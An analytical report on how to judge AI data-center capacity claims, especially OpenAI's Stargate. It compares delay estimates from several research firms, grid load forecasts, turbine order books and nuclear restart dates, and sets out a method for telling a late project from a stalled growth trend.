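On 29 April 2026 OpenAI said it had passed its goal of 10 gigawatts (GW) of American computing capacity, years before the 2029 deadline, according to Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI says Stargate is ahead of schedule on adding US compute capacity* (2026). About 0.3 GW was operating that month at Stargate, the data-center program OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI was presumably counting capacity it had arranged to use, most of which was not yet built.

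### What a gigawatt figure can mean

A data center passes through several stages, and a firm can give a figure in gigawatts for any of them. The last column shows figures for a hypothetical campus.

| Stage | What has happened | What outsiders can check | Invented campus (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The developer has published a plan | Press releases | 1.0 |
| Financed | Lenders or investors have committed money | Company filings | 0.6 |
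| Permitted | Officials have approved the buildings and any power plant | Public records | 0.5 |
| Under construction | Builders are at work | Satellite images | 0.4 |
| Energized | Electricity reaches the buildings | Substations, utility statements | 0.2 |
| Operating | Chips are installed and running | Mostly company statements | 0.1 |

A journalist could correctly report this campus's capacity as 1 GW, 0.4 GW or 0.1 GW. Real projects don't always follow this order. At the Stargate site in New Mexico, builders were laying foundations in early 2026 while the planned power plants still had no permits.

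Comparisons also depend on whether a figure counts IT power, which is what the computers draw, or total facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and other equipment. For the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage gives 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a site-by-site report from a research group that tracks large data centers, puts the total at about 2 GW. If the campus were promised in total power but measured in IT power, it would appear to fall about 30% short even if it were built in full.

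"Delivered" can mean two different things. In Shackelford County, Vantage delivers a building by handing it over finished to its tenant, who still has to fill it with computers. When Oracle says it has delivered a building in Abilene, Texas, Epoch takes this to mean that the chips are in place and ready to use.

### Checking from satellite images, permits and chillers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large AI data centers are hard to hide because they need so many chillers, the machines that carry heat away. Analysts can measure the chillers in satellite images to estimate how much heat they remove, and from that, roughly how much power the computers can use. They then compare this estimate with building and air permits, which may include blueprints and completion dates.

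Epoch AI usually estimates that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished. This allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch waits until it sees evidence of both.

Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity could be too high or too low by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans run. But they were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch knew the true capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had another figure for comparison. Outsiders may also notice a milestone late, because sharp images arrive irregularly.

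Epoch AI still overestimated how much of Abilene, the best-known site, was operating. In an image from 24 March 2026, four of the eight buildings looked complete, although fewer cars were parked beside the newer two. Epoch's report of 17 April counted all four as operating, with 600 megawatts (MW) of total power. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which Epoch converts to about 300 MW of total power. Epoch then cut its estimate to two buildings and moved its date for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

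Satellite images are better evidence that a data center isn't running than that it is. A building without a roof or chillers isn't operating, but one that looks finished may still need chips, cables or testing.

### How many projects are late

The most widely repeated warning came from the research firm Sightline Climate, whose *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) describes a database of 777 data centers worldwide, all larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. In February only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although large data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Wang expected 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late.

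Sightline's forecast is for less delay than the construction figures suggest. If only the 5 GW already under construction opened in 2026, 69% of the capacity due that year would be late. For only 30–50% to be late, another 3 to 6 GW with no visible construction in February would have to open by December. Sightline must have expected some sites to be built very quickly, or assumed that it was missing some of the work under way.

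Either way, the forecast implied growth, since even half of 16 GW would be 8 GW, and Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opened in 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to set a record (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

Sightline based its forecast partly on 2025, but published accounts of that year differ. Wang writes that 26% of expected capacity slipped, whereas Latitude Media (2026) reports that 26% of 110 projects did. The two shares would differ if large projects slipped more often than small ones. For 2026, Sightline counts capacity as late if it doesn't open by the end of the year, so a data center that opens in January instead of December is late.

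Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects, but after Bloomberg reported Sightline's figures for the United States in April, Futurism (2026) wrote that half of the American data centers due in 2026 would face "delays or outright cancellations". The July article by Patrizio credits the estimate to a firm called Currence, but its figures of 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW match those in Sightline's February text. The article almost certainly repeats Sightline's count, so it doesn't confirm the result.

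In a June research note, the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW of data center capacity due in the United States in 2026, with 12 GW under construction, according to The Register. There had been no substantial construction on as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028.

SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, estimated that about 40% of the American data center projects due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months. The company looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

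Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that about 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters had historically opened on time. The other 28% is close to Sightline's 26% for 2025, so it seems normal for about a quarter of projects to be late. Goldman Sachs expected more delays this time, with 60% of the capacity due within a year arriving on time and only about 50% over two years.

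The lowest figure comes from Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which covers more than 350 projects above 100 MW. Uptime expects developers to build half of them, and half of those to reach their planned power, so that a quarter of the planned total comes into use. This calculation seems to leave out the power from campuses that are built but fall short of their plans. If those campuses reached half of their planned power on average, the share would be about 38%.

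| Count | Region and sample | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, for Sightline | World, over 50 MW, announced since 2024 | 5 of 16 GW under construction; 30–50% late | Open by the end of 2026 |
| Jefferies, in The Register | United States | 12 of 24 GW under construction | Construction has begun |
| SynMax, in Tom's Hardware | United States, due in 2026 | About 40% of projects late | Over three months behind |
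| Goldman Sachs | United States, due within a year | About 40% of capacity late | Open on the scheduled date |
| Uptime Institute | Over 100 MW, announced since 2021 | 75% of planned power never used | No deadline |

The tests and units differ, but the difference in samples probably matters most. Jefferies found more capacity due in the United States than Sightline found in the whole world, so Sightline's database must leave out a lot. Goldman's figures are closer to those from Jefferies. Its analysts forecast that 11.5 GW would open in the last three quarters of 2026, after 2.2 GW in the first. If 11.5 GW is 60% of what developers had scheduled for those three quarters, the full schedule for the year was about 21 GW.

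Analysts disagree on how much data center capacity opened in 2025. Sightline's figure is nearly 6 GW worldwide, and Goldman's is 8.5 GW for the United States alone. Jefferies gives 8.9 GW in a global comparison of supply and demand, according to *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026). Totals for capacity under construction also depend on scope. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, puts the IT capacity under construction worldwide at over 23 GW, but that includes projects regardless of when they are due.

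### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, criticized these counts in June. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) acknowledges delays and describes several. But over the previous six months, the firm's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for data centers that developers build and rent out had changed by less than 5%.

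SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline's sample is far too small. The sample included about 12 GW due in the United States, of which 5 GW was under construction. SemiAnalysis's satellite data showed more than 5 GW under construction at sites that just two cloud companies were building for themselves. SemiAnalysis also argues that a database of big public announcements is bound to contain too many speculative projects from inexperienced developers.

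SemiAnalysis also objects to counting projects as delayed when nobody should have expected them in 2026. Getting from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years. SemiAnalysis assigns early-stage projects to 2028 or later and considers a large surplus of them normal, because announcing a data center costs little. When such a project fails at a county hearing, equipment makers lose nothing, because the developer had not ordered anything from them.

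SemiAnalysis identifies serious projects by looking for at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. It also checks whether the developer has paid deposits on equipment with long delivery times. Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but the developer's website had little more than a contact button, and satellite images showed no work. Another developer, Cloudburst, promised 50 MW in 2026 as the first part of a 1.2 GW campus. Some trackers listed all 1.2 GW as due that year, so if the first part were late, they would overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

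New developers can be late even when the project is real. DataOne, which had never built an American data center, promised 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 for the cloud company Nebius. About 25 MW was ready in mid-December, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four. That is still very fast for the industry, and the project was badly late only because the schedule was so ambitious. Core Scientific, another newer operator, missed its end-of-2025 target of 250 MW for the cloud company CoreWeave after problems with permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips.

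According to SemiAnalysis, established firms order transformers early, hold land in several places and know the local officials. If one county resists, they can quietly move the project to another. Sightline agrees that delays are worst among smaller and newer firms. But QTS, a large and long-established developer, has also had delays. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of the nearly 5 GW QTS announced after January 2024 was still under construction after missing its 2025 dates. Unlike most developers, QTS publishes the status of its projects, so others may have similar delays that aren't public.

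SemiAnalysis is probably right about Sightline's sample, since the totals from Jefferies and Goldman are also much larger than Sightline's. It is less convincing when it calls the rival estimates AI-generated work that takes announcements at face value, because Sightline argued that many announced projects would not open on time. SemiAnalysis and Sightline both expected much of the unstarted capacity to miss 2026, but disagreed about whether to call it delayed. SemiAnalysis's approach is better for judging whether AI computing will keep growing, because canceling a project that was never going to open does not change how much capacity gets built. Sightline's approach is a reasonable test of whether announcements are reliable.

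SemiAnalysis's stable forecast also isn't proof of accuracy. In June, it said it had "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. The prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance, but the actual figure wasn't yet known.

### What was running by late 2026

To meet Goldman's forecast for 2026, an average of 3.8 GW would have to open in each of the remaining three quarters, after 2.2 GW opened in the first. Even if only half of the remaining 11.5 GW opened, the year's total would be about 8 GW, slightly below the record set in 2025.

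In late November, Epoch AI estimated that the 99 sites it tracks had 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of total power. Both figures include everything built in earlier years. The list is far from complete, and in September, when it had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Customers were taking nearly all the capacity that opened. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that vacancy in the main American markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. But setbacks were also increasing. By mid-October, a regulatory research firm had counted at least 47 large American projects that during the year had been delayed, had been withdrawn or had failed to win approval. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, relays this count from the Financial Times but gives no total in gigawatts, so the count can't be compared with the capacity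 that opened.

### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The partners promised $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion right away. *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* gives a power target of 10 GW.

Six months later the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had signed no deals, as *Stargate's Rocky Path* (2026) recounts. SoftBank and OpenAI were now aiming for one small data center in Ohio by the end of 2025. OpenAI did sign an agreement with Oracle that summer for another 4.5 GW.

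By April 2026, Epoch could see work at all seven American sites, which had a combined planned capacity of over 9 GW. The table gives total power and includes Epoch's correction for Abilene.

| Site | Planned (GW) | April 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Two of eight buildings running | Six delivered by 10 September |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Roofing on the first of ten buildings | Nothing running in July |
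| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Foundations | Main buildings going up in June; gas pipeline delayed |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Frame and roof of the first building | First building due by October |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations | Two buildings about half roofed |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations of the first building | – |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some cleared land | – |

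Work at Abilene began in mid-2024, more than half a year before the White House event. The developer, Crusoe, put up the first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest time the research firm Cleanview had measured. The pace then slipped for the next two buildings, which permits had scheduled for March 2026. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says they were still not online in June, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* says they had been running since about 23 May.

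On 10 September Oracle told investors that six buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW of IT power, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch lists all eight buildings, with 824 MW, as running from 1 November. Epoch extrapolated that date from how long the third building took, because its latest image is from July and Oracle gave no date for the last two. Crusoe originally planned to power up the later buildings by mid-2026, so the site is a few months late.

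The six delivered buildings need about 0.9 GW of total power, less than a tenth of the 10 GW promised, and 20 of the program's 48 months had passed by September. The program could still succeed, because Epoch expected most of the other sites to be finished only at the end of 2028. But nearly all of the promised capacity still depends on sites where nothing was running when Epoch last reported on them.

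SynMax singled out two of those sites, Shackelford County and Milam County. It thought one Shackelford building might be ready by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic. All three companies denied the delays. OpenAI said its construction program was "on schedule", Oracle said every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy said the same of Milam County.

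These denials are hard to test because, as Latitude Media notes, the Stargate partners don't share their timelines. Tom's Hardware reports that the whole Shackelford campus is due in late 2026, but Epoch gives that date only for the first building. If Epoch is right, the campus could be on schedule in late 2026 with nine of its ten buildings unfinished.

In New Mexico the evidence of delay is much stronger. The site needs a new gas pipeline, and in March the state land office refused to let it cross state land. In April Oracle withdrew its plan for gas turbines, which was stuck in the air-permit process, and switched to fuel cells, which need the same gas. In May the federal energy regulator began a full review. In August the pipeline's start moved to 2027, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов*.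 SemiAnalysis expects the site to have no power before 2029. In June Oracle had told investors it would deliver to its customer in the first half of 2027. In September it warned its partners that power might come late, but kept its opening date.

OpenAI has changed its plans elsewhere too. In March 2026 it dropped a planned expansion of Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW in favor of other locations, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Because Microsoft is using that site, a count of OpenAI's projects alone would overstate the capacity lost. In August OpenAI had to postpone a $20 billion project near the Georgia coast after a problem with the utility (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

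### Projects finished quickly

Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, much faster. It announced the site in June 2024 and launched it in August. xAI says it took 122 days to get 100,000 Nvidia GPUs running and another 92 days to double that number.

The 122 days xAI took on Colossus show how fast a rich company can fit out an existing building, but they are a poor guide to how long a new gigawatt campus takes. xAI moved into an empty factory and relied heavily on mobile gas turbines until the grid connection was ready, at first without the air permits a permanent plant would need. The first 100,000 GPUs also drew only about 150 MW, roughly an eighth of what Abilene will use.

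Its successor, Colossus 2, is a fairer comparison. In January 2026 Musk announced that it was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images suggested that it had enough cooling for only about 350 MW. It reached a gigawatt several months later, and by late November Epoch listed it as the largest AI data center in the world, with 1,246 MW of IT power.

Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has grown faster than Stargate's Abilene site. According to Cleanview, Amazon began at about the same time as Crusoe did in Abilene, finished the first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. OpenAI's partners had chosen to build their own power plants because they thought the grid would be too slow, but New Carlisle runs on grid power.

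### Which announcements have proved reliable

The most reliable announcements came late in a project, when the firm already had a building or a construction site, a source of power and an order for chips. Colossus was a few months from launch when the public first heard of it, and Abilene was well under way when Trump announced Stargate. Such announcements are of little use for predicting the distant future, but they usually came true within months of the stated date. Goldman's on-time estimates fit this pattern, falling from 60% for the next year to 50% for the next two.

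Money and experience helped less when the power supply was unsettled. Oracle and its partners could afford the New Mexico campus and had begun building it, but one missing pipeline may delay all 2.2 GW. An announcement that names a connected substation or a permitted power plant is therefore more credible than one that gives only the size of the investment.

Program totals such as $500 billion or 10 GW have the weakest record so far, although Stargate's deadline is still more than two years away. OpenAI declared its 10 GW goal met when about 3% of that capacity was running at Stargate. Oracle's September statement about Abilene was much more useful because it gave the number of finished buildings and a figure in megawatts, both of which outsiders can check.

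A firm that lowers its own forecast also deserves more attention than one that insists it is on schedule, because it gains little by admitting a problem. OpenAI may soon lower its forecast. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that in November the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027, after candidates who favor restricting data centers won in the US elections.

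## Power forecasts and promised generation

PJM runs the power grid for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. In its January load forecast, PJM (2026) projected that summer peak demand would rise by 65.7 GW, or 42%, between 2026 and 2036. Most of that growth comes from data centers that developers have asked local utilities to connect.

### From requests to a load forecast

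Each utility in PJM's territory collects these requests and reports those it considers likely. PJM then turns them into a forecast. Slides by Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, show the steps:

- PJM counts a project as firm if the developer has signed a commitment for electric service or construction, and otherwise as non-firm.
- It assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to grow from its first load to its full load.
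- It assumes that the data center will use 70% of the power requested, unless the utility has evidence for another figure.
- In most zones it leaves non-firm projects out entirely before 2030 and counts half of their load from then on.
- It checks the total against national projections, which it judged could support about 30 GW of data-center growth in its territory from 2025 to 2030, and scales many of the non-firm projects down further.

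PJM needs the last step because it can't tell which requests are duplicates. *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don't exist yet* (Levy, 2025) reports that developers often file requests with several utilities and, for competitive reasons, don't tell each one about the others. One project can then raise several utilities' forecasts.

Suppose a developer wants to open one 600 MW data center in the 2030s and files for it with three utilities in PJM. The developer has a 60% chance of building the center and will build at most one.

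| Method | Load in the forecast (MW) |
|---|---|
| Add up the requests | 1,800 |
| Each utility applies the 60% chance | 1,080 |
| PJM's rules for non-firm projects, before national scaling | 630 |
| One project, 60% chance, 70% utilization | 252 |

Even a careful utility will overestimate demand at its site if it doesn't know about the developer's other two filings. It may judge correctly that the developer has a 60% chance of building, but if the three sites are equally attractive, the chance at its own site is only 20%. PJM's cuts remove most of the excess, but the forecast is still 2.5 times too high. If the developer signs with one utility and the others keep its old requests on file, the forecast rises to 840 MW for a data center that will use 420 MW.

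The same rules can make the forecast too low before 2030, because a project with no signed commitment counts as zero, however likely it is to go ahead.

### How much of the demand is signed

Utilities nationwide have received requests for more than 1,000 GW of power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that they will commit to about 28% of it, according to Asim's *The Phantom Power Demand Problem*, a blog post for a company that sells land and energy data.

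Utilities use "committed" to mean several things. According to Latitude Media's *Not all data center commitments are created equal*, Jefferies added up everything that 19 utilities call committed or firm and got 187 GW. The total fell to 151 GW when Jefferies required signs of binding financial backing, and to 107 GW when it required disclosed contract terms. Formal electric service agreements covered only 69 GW. American Electric Power had the largest total, 56 GW, twice what it had reported four months earlier, but 36 GW was in Texas, where developers had signed only letters of intent. Duke Energy reported 4.5 GW, all of it under construction. Duke's number is probably more useful than American Electric Power's for predicting the next few years.

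Another approach is to estimate demand from chip sales, which avoids counting duplicate filings because a developer that files three times still needs only one set of chips. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that BloombergNEF's model forecasts American data-center demand of about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033. That is very large growth, but the 2030 figure is less than an eighth of the requests. Forecasts of chip sales can also be wrong.

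Australia has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025) estimates that six-sevenths of the 44 GW of connection requests there was phantom demand, which leaves about 6 GW.

### Filters added in 2025 and 2026

Under Texas's old process, a company could join the queue for a grid connection by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A 2025 state law now requires developers to disclose their other requests in Texas and show a substantial financial commitment. In June 2026 regulators approved Batch Zero, in which ERCOT, the state's grid operator, will study the more mature projects together instead of one at a time. Most applicants had until 24 July to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Butler Snow's *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*.

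The security for a 600 MW project comes to $30 million. Nvidia expects to earn $40 billion per gigawatt from its newest systems, so the same project would spend about $24 billion on Nvidia equipment alone. A developer with a customer and financing could easily post the security, but it is a lot of money for a speculator with an option on land. ERCOT soon announced that it would miss its August deadline for classifying the projects, so developers' dates in Texas now also depend on how long the classification takes.

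Ohio has clearer results. In 2025, the utility AEP Ohio introduced a tariff that requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that the utility's pipeline then fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. BloombergNEF considers the evidence stronger for such financial commitments than for simple maturity requirements, and found no evidence yet that Batch Zero helps.

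In June 2026, federal regulators ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting customers above 50 MW, according to the law firm White & Case.

These filters improve the forecasts but make them harder to compare over time. PJM's January forecast for the 2028 peak was 4.4 GW lower than the previous year's, partly because near-term projects now had to be firm. Someone who saw only the two numbers might conclude that demand was weakening. The 17 GW or more that disappeared in Ohio could give the same impression, though most of it was probably never likely to be built.

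### Forecasts that were too high or too low

The American power industry has failed to foresee a slowdown before. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and in 1974 utilities expected this to continue for another ten years. Peak demand instead grew by less than 3% a year, because fuel prices rose and customers used power more efficiently. After ten years, the forecast was about 50% too high. Utilities lowered their forecasts each year but still overestimated growth, much as the chip roadmap did with clock speed after 2005. They eventually canceled more than 100 planned nuclear reactors.

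In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency warned that American data centers, which had used about 61 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2006, could use more than 100 billion by 2011. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used about 70 billion in 2014. Computing had kept growing quickly, but electricity use had nearly stopped growing because servers had become more efficient and firms had moved work into better-run facilities. A power forecast that proves too high is therefore poor evidence about how much computing grew.

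Recent short-term forecasts have been a little low. PJM (2026) compares its 2025 forecast of large loads, mostly data centers, with the actual loads at that summer's peak. In the four zones with published data, the forecasts add up to 7,566 MW and the actual loads to 8,167 MW, or 8% more. The load in Dominion's zone, which includes the huge data-center cluster in northern Virginia, was 12% above the forecast. These results are reassuring about the method, but they can't validate a forecast for 2036, because PJM made the 2025 forecast only months ahead, when most of the buildings already existed.

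Longer-term forecasts have been rising. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, gives a range for 2030 that is 60% higher than in the institute's previous scenarios. Data centers would use 9–17% of American electricity, compared with 4–5% now. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, even though 2030 is only four years away.

### How many planned power plants get built

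Power plants also wait in line for a grid connection, and Lawrence Berkeley has tracked the outcomes for many years. Of the capacity that developers requested from 2000 to 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025, 75% had been withdrawn and 12% was still undecided, the American Public Power Association reports. Developers withdraw more than 40% of projects even after signing a connection agreement. Projects that get built typically take over five years from request to operation.

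The country added plenty of generation over those years despite a completion rate of 13%. Filing used to be cheap, and developers often entered several sites to learn what each connection would cost, as data-center developers do now. A low completion rate is therefore normal. A sharp fall in the capacity that starts operating each year would be a much better warning.

Gas projects in US grid queues have been completed at a higher rate than average. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* (2025) cites a study of requests from 2000 to 2018 in which 32% of gas plants came online, compared with 14% of solar projects. Gas capacity in the queues grew by 86% in 2025, to 253 GW. If 32% of that capacity were completed, about 81 GW would come online. That estimate may be too high, because only 18% of the queued gas capacity, or about 46 GW, has at least a draft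 connection agreement, and developers now wait years for turbines.

### Gas turbines

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. By the end of 2025, customers had ordered or reserved about 83 GW of turbines from GE Vernova. Roughly half were firm orders, and the rest were slot reservations, for which a customer pays to hold a place on the production schedule. The company planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026 and 24 GW a year by 2028. At those rates, it would need about four years to build them all.

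An order book is better evidence than a connection queue, because each order has cost a buyer money and is for a separate machine. It also roughly limits how much new capacity is possible. Developers can't open more gigawatts of large new gas plants in 2028 than turbine makers plan to ship that year, whatever the queues contain. But the order book covers customers all over the world, and a turbine still needs a site, a pipeline and a permit.

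Customers have cancelled turbine orders before, despite having paid deposits. American power companies rushed to order turbines around 2000, and many paid fees to cancel after electricity prices fell and Enron collapsed. Manufacturers had too much capacity again in 2017, when Siemens estimated that the world's factories could build about 400 large turbines a year for a market of about 110. This history helps explain why GE Vernova has expanded more slowly than its order book has grown. Mitsubishi has been bolder, saying in 2025 that it would double its capacity within two years.

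The makers' expansion plans are also informative, because the makers risk their own money and would suffer most from a bust. If they began to cut these plans while the utilities' load forecasts kept rising, the cuts would probably be more reliable evidence than the forecasts.

### Nuclear restarts and small reactors

Technology firms have signed several agreements for nuclear power. The table gives the dates the developers had published by the end of 2025, with the year of each announcement in brackets.

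| Project | First date | Later date | Unproven step at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades restart, Michigan | Late 2025 (2023) | Early 2026 (2025) | Running a reactor again after its retirement |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 restart, for Microsoft | 2028 (2024) | 2027 (2025) | Federal approval, grid upgrades |
| Duane Arnold restart, Iowa, for Google | Late 2028 (2025) | Early 2029 (2025) | Federal approval, new cooling towers |
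| TerraPower, Wyoming | 2028 (2021) | 2030 (2022) | Supply of special fuel, first plant of its design |
| Oklo, Idaho | 2026 or 2027 (2023) | Late 2027 or early 2028 (2025) | License, fuel, first plant of its design |
| Kairos, Tennessee, for Google | 2030 (2024) | 2030 (2025) | Demonstration reactor, due in 2027 |
| X-energy, Washington State, for Amazon | Early 2030s (2024) | 2030s (2025) | License, fuel factory, first plant of its design |

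The restart dates are more credible because the buildings and grid connections already exist and the reactors ran for decades. Palisades missed its first restart date, but the owners of Three Mile Island brought theirs forward by a year after PJM agreed to speed up the grid connection.

The small reactors use designs that nobody has run commercially, and first-of-a-kind plants have a poor record. NuScale planned to start the first small reactor of its design in Idaho in 2026, then moved the date to 2029. In November 2023, NuScale and the utilities that were going to buy the power canceled the project, after the expected price of the power had risen by more than half. Large reactors of a new design have been late too. The two at Vogtle in Georgia were due in 2016 and 2017 and entered service in 2023 and 2024.

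Amazon's change from "early 2030s" to "2030s" is hard to assess because the new wording allows a delay of several years without a missed date. Its ambition of 5 GW by 2039 is mainly a hope. A construction permit, a fuel contract or an order for a reactor vessel would be better evidence of progress.

These dates have little bearing on whether AI computing will stall in the next few years. The three restarts would supply a total of about 2.25 GW, part of it for ordinary customers. By Goldman Sachs' count, the United States opened 8.5 GW of data centers in 2025, so the restarts would cover about three months of growth at that pace. Even if every small reactor in the table were five years late, the effect before 2030 would be tiny.

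### When a project finishes despite the grid

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a late grid connection means a late data center. When xAI launched Colossus in August 2024, the local utility could supply only about a third of the power it needed. Someone who relied on the grid plan would have expected most of the GPUs to sit idle into 2025, but xAI ran them on mobile turbines.

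Many developers now plan to do the same. Projects that rely wholly or partly on their own generation make up fewer than 10% of announced data centers but nearly half of announced capacity, according to figures Patrizio reports. BloombergNEF attributes the trend to grid delays and the large profits from starting early. Texas has made such projects easier by offering alternative routes to customers that reduce their draw on the grid, as The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) explains.

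Instead of large turbines, developers can generate power on site with smaller turbines, piston engines or fuel cells, which cost more per unit of electricity but often arrive sooner. Bloom Energy said in 2025 that it had supplied fuel cells to an Oracle site in 55 days, after promising 90.

The grid may also have more room than its plans suggest, because planners size it for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new load without new power plants if the new customers cut their use 0.25% of the time. A data center could do this by using batteries or backup generators, or by postponing some of its work.

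Plans for on-site power deserve the same skepticism as any other announcement. They rely on some of the same turbines, and most need gas, which the Stargate campus in New Mexico still lacks. For a site that can't get grid power until 2030, the most useful checks are whether its generators have arrived, it has an air permit, and a gas line reaches the site.

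## How to tell a late project from a stalled trend

A site's generators, permits and gas lines can show whether it will open on time, but not whether growth is ending, which depends on the next site and on what other firms build in the meantime.

### A procedure for reading a roadmap

These six steps apply to a chip roadmap, a power forecast or a data-center announcement.

1. Identify the physical quantity. In Cottier (2026), *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, the unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip with 8-bit numbers. The record therefore can't rise just because a chip maker starts quoting 4-bit speeds. The definition of a site matters too. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, so a firm could link two distant campuses for one training run without setting a record.
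2. Decide whether the figure is a target, a forecast or a commitment, because a miss means something different for each. If it is a commitment, consider what the firm gained by making it.
3. Compare editions for the same year. BloombergNEF put American data-center demand in 2035 at about 78 GW in April 2025, 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026, as James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Revisions that large make the forecast look unreliable, but they give no sign of a stall. For a dated project, compare the remaining wait. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, 22 months later. A year on, the date was the second quarter of 2028, still about 18 months away.
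4. Find the step that nobody has demonstrated. A campus twice as large as an existing one mostly repeats known work, so it is more likely to be late than impossible. Kyber's midplane is a better candidate for a real barrier.
5. Look for money spent and work visible. Epoch estimated a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion of it for computing hardware. A finished building with no computers in it therefore represents only about a third of the investment.
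6. Ask whether another firm or method can take over. In Epoch AI's table of record holders, sites belonging to five companies held the computing record between August 2024 and May 2026. If Meta had never opened its Prometheus campus, the record at the end of that period would have been about 690,000 H100-equivalents instead of 760,000.

### The arithmetic of slips

Suppose a quantity doubles every T months. If one project is s months late and everything after it moves back by the same amount, the quantity is lower than planned by a factor of 2<sup>s/T</sup> at any later date, but it grows as fast as before. If every doubling takes s months longer than planned, the doubling time becomes T + s and growth is permanently slower.

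Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power in a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 (2<sup>12/10</sup>) a year. A single 12-month slip would leave the record one year's growth lower. A three-month slip at every doubling would stretch the doubling time to 13 months and cut yearly growth to a factor of 1.9.

This table gives the month in which each doubling would arrive:

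| Doubling | Planned | One 12-month slip | Three months at every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| 2nd | 20 | 32 | 26 |
| 3rd | 30 | 42 | 39 |
| 4th | 40 | 52 | 52 |
| 5th | 50 | 62 | 65 |

For more than four years, the single slip looks worse than the repeated slips. After ten years, however, the shortfall would be a factor of 2.3 from the single slip and 6.8 from the repeated slips. The size of the first delay is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to check whether the lateness grows from one milestone to the next.

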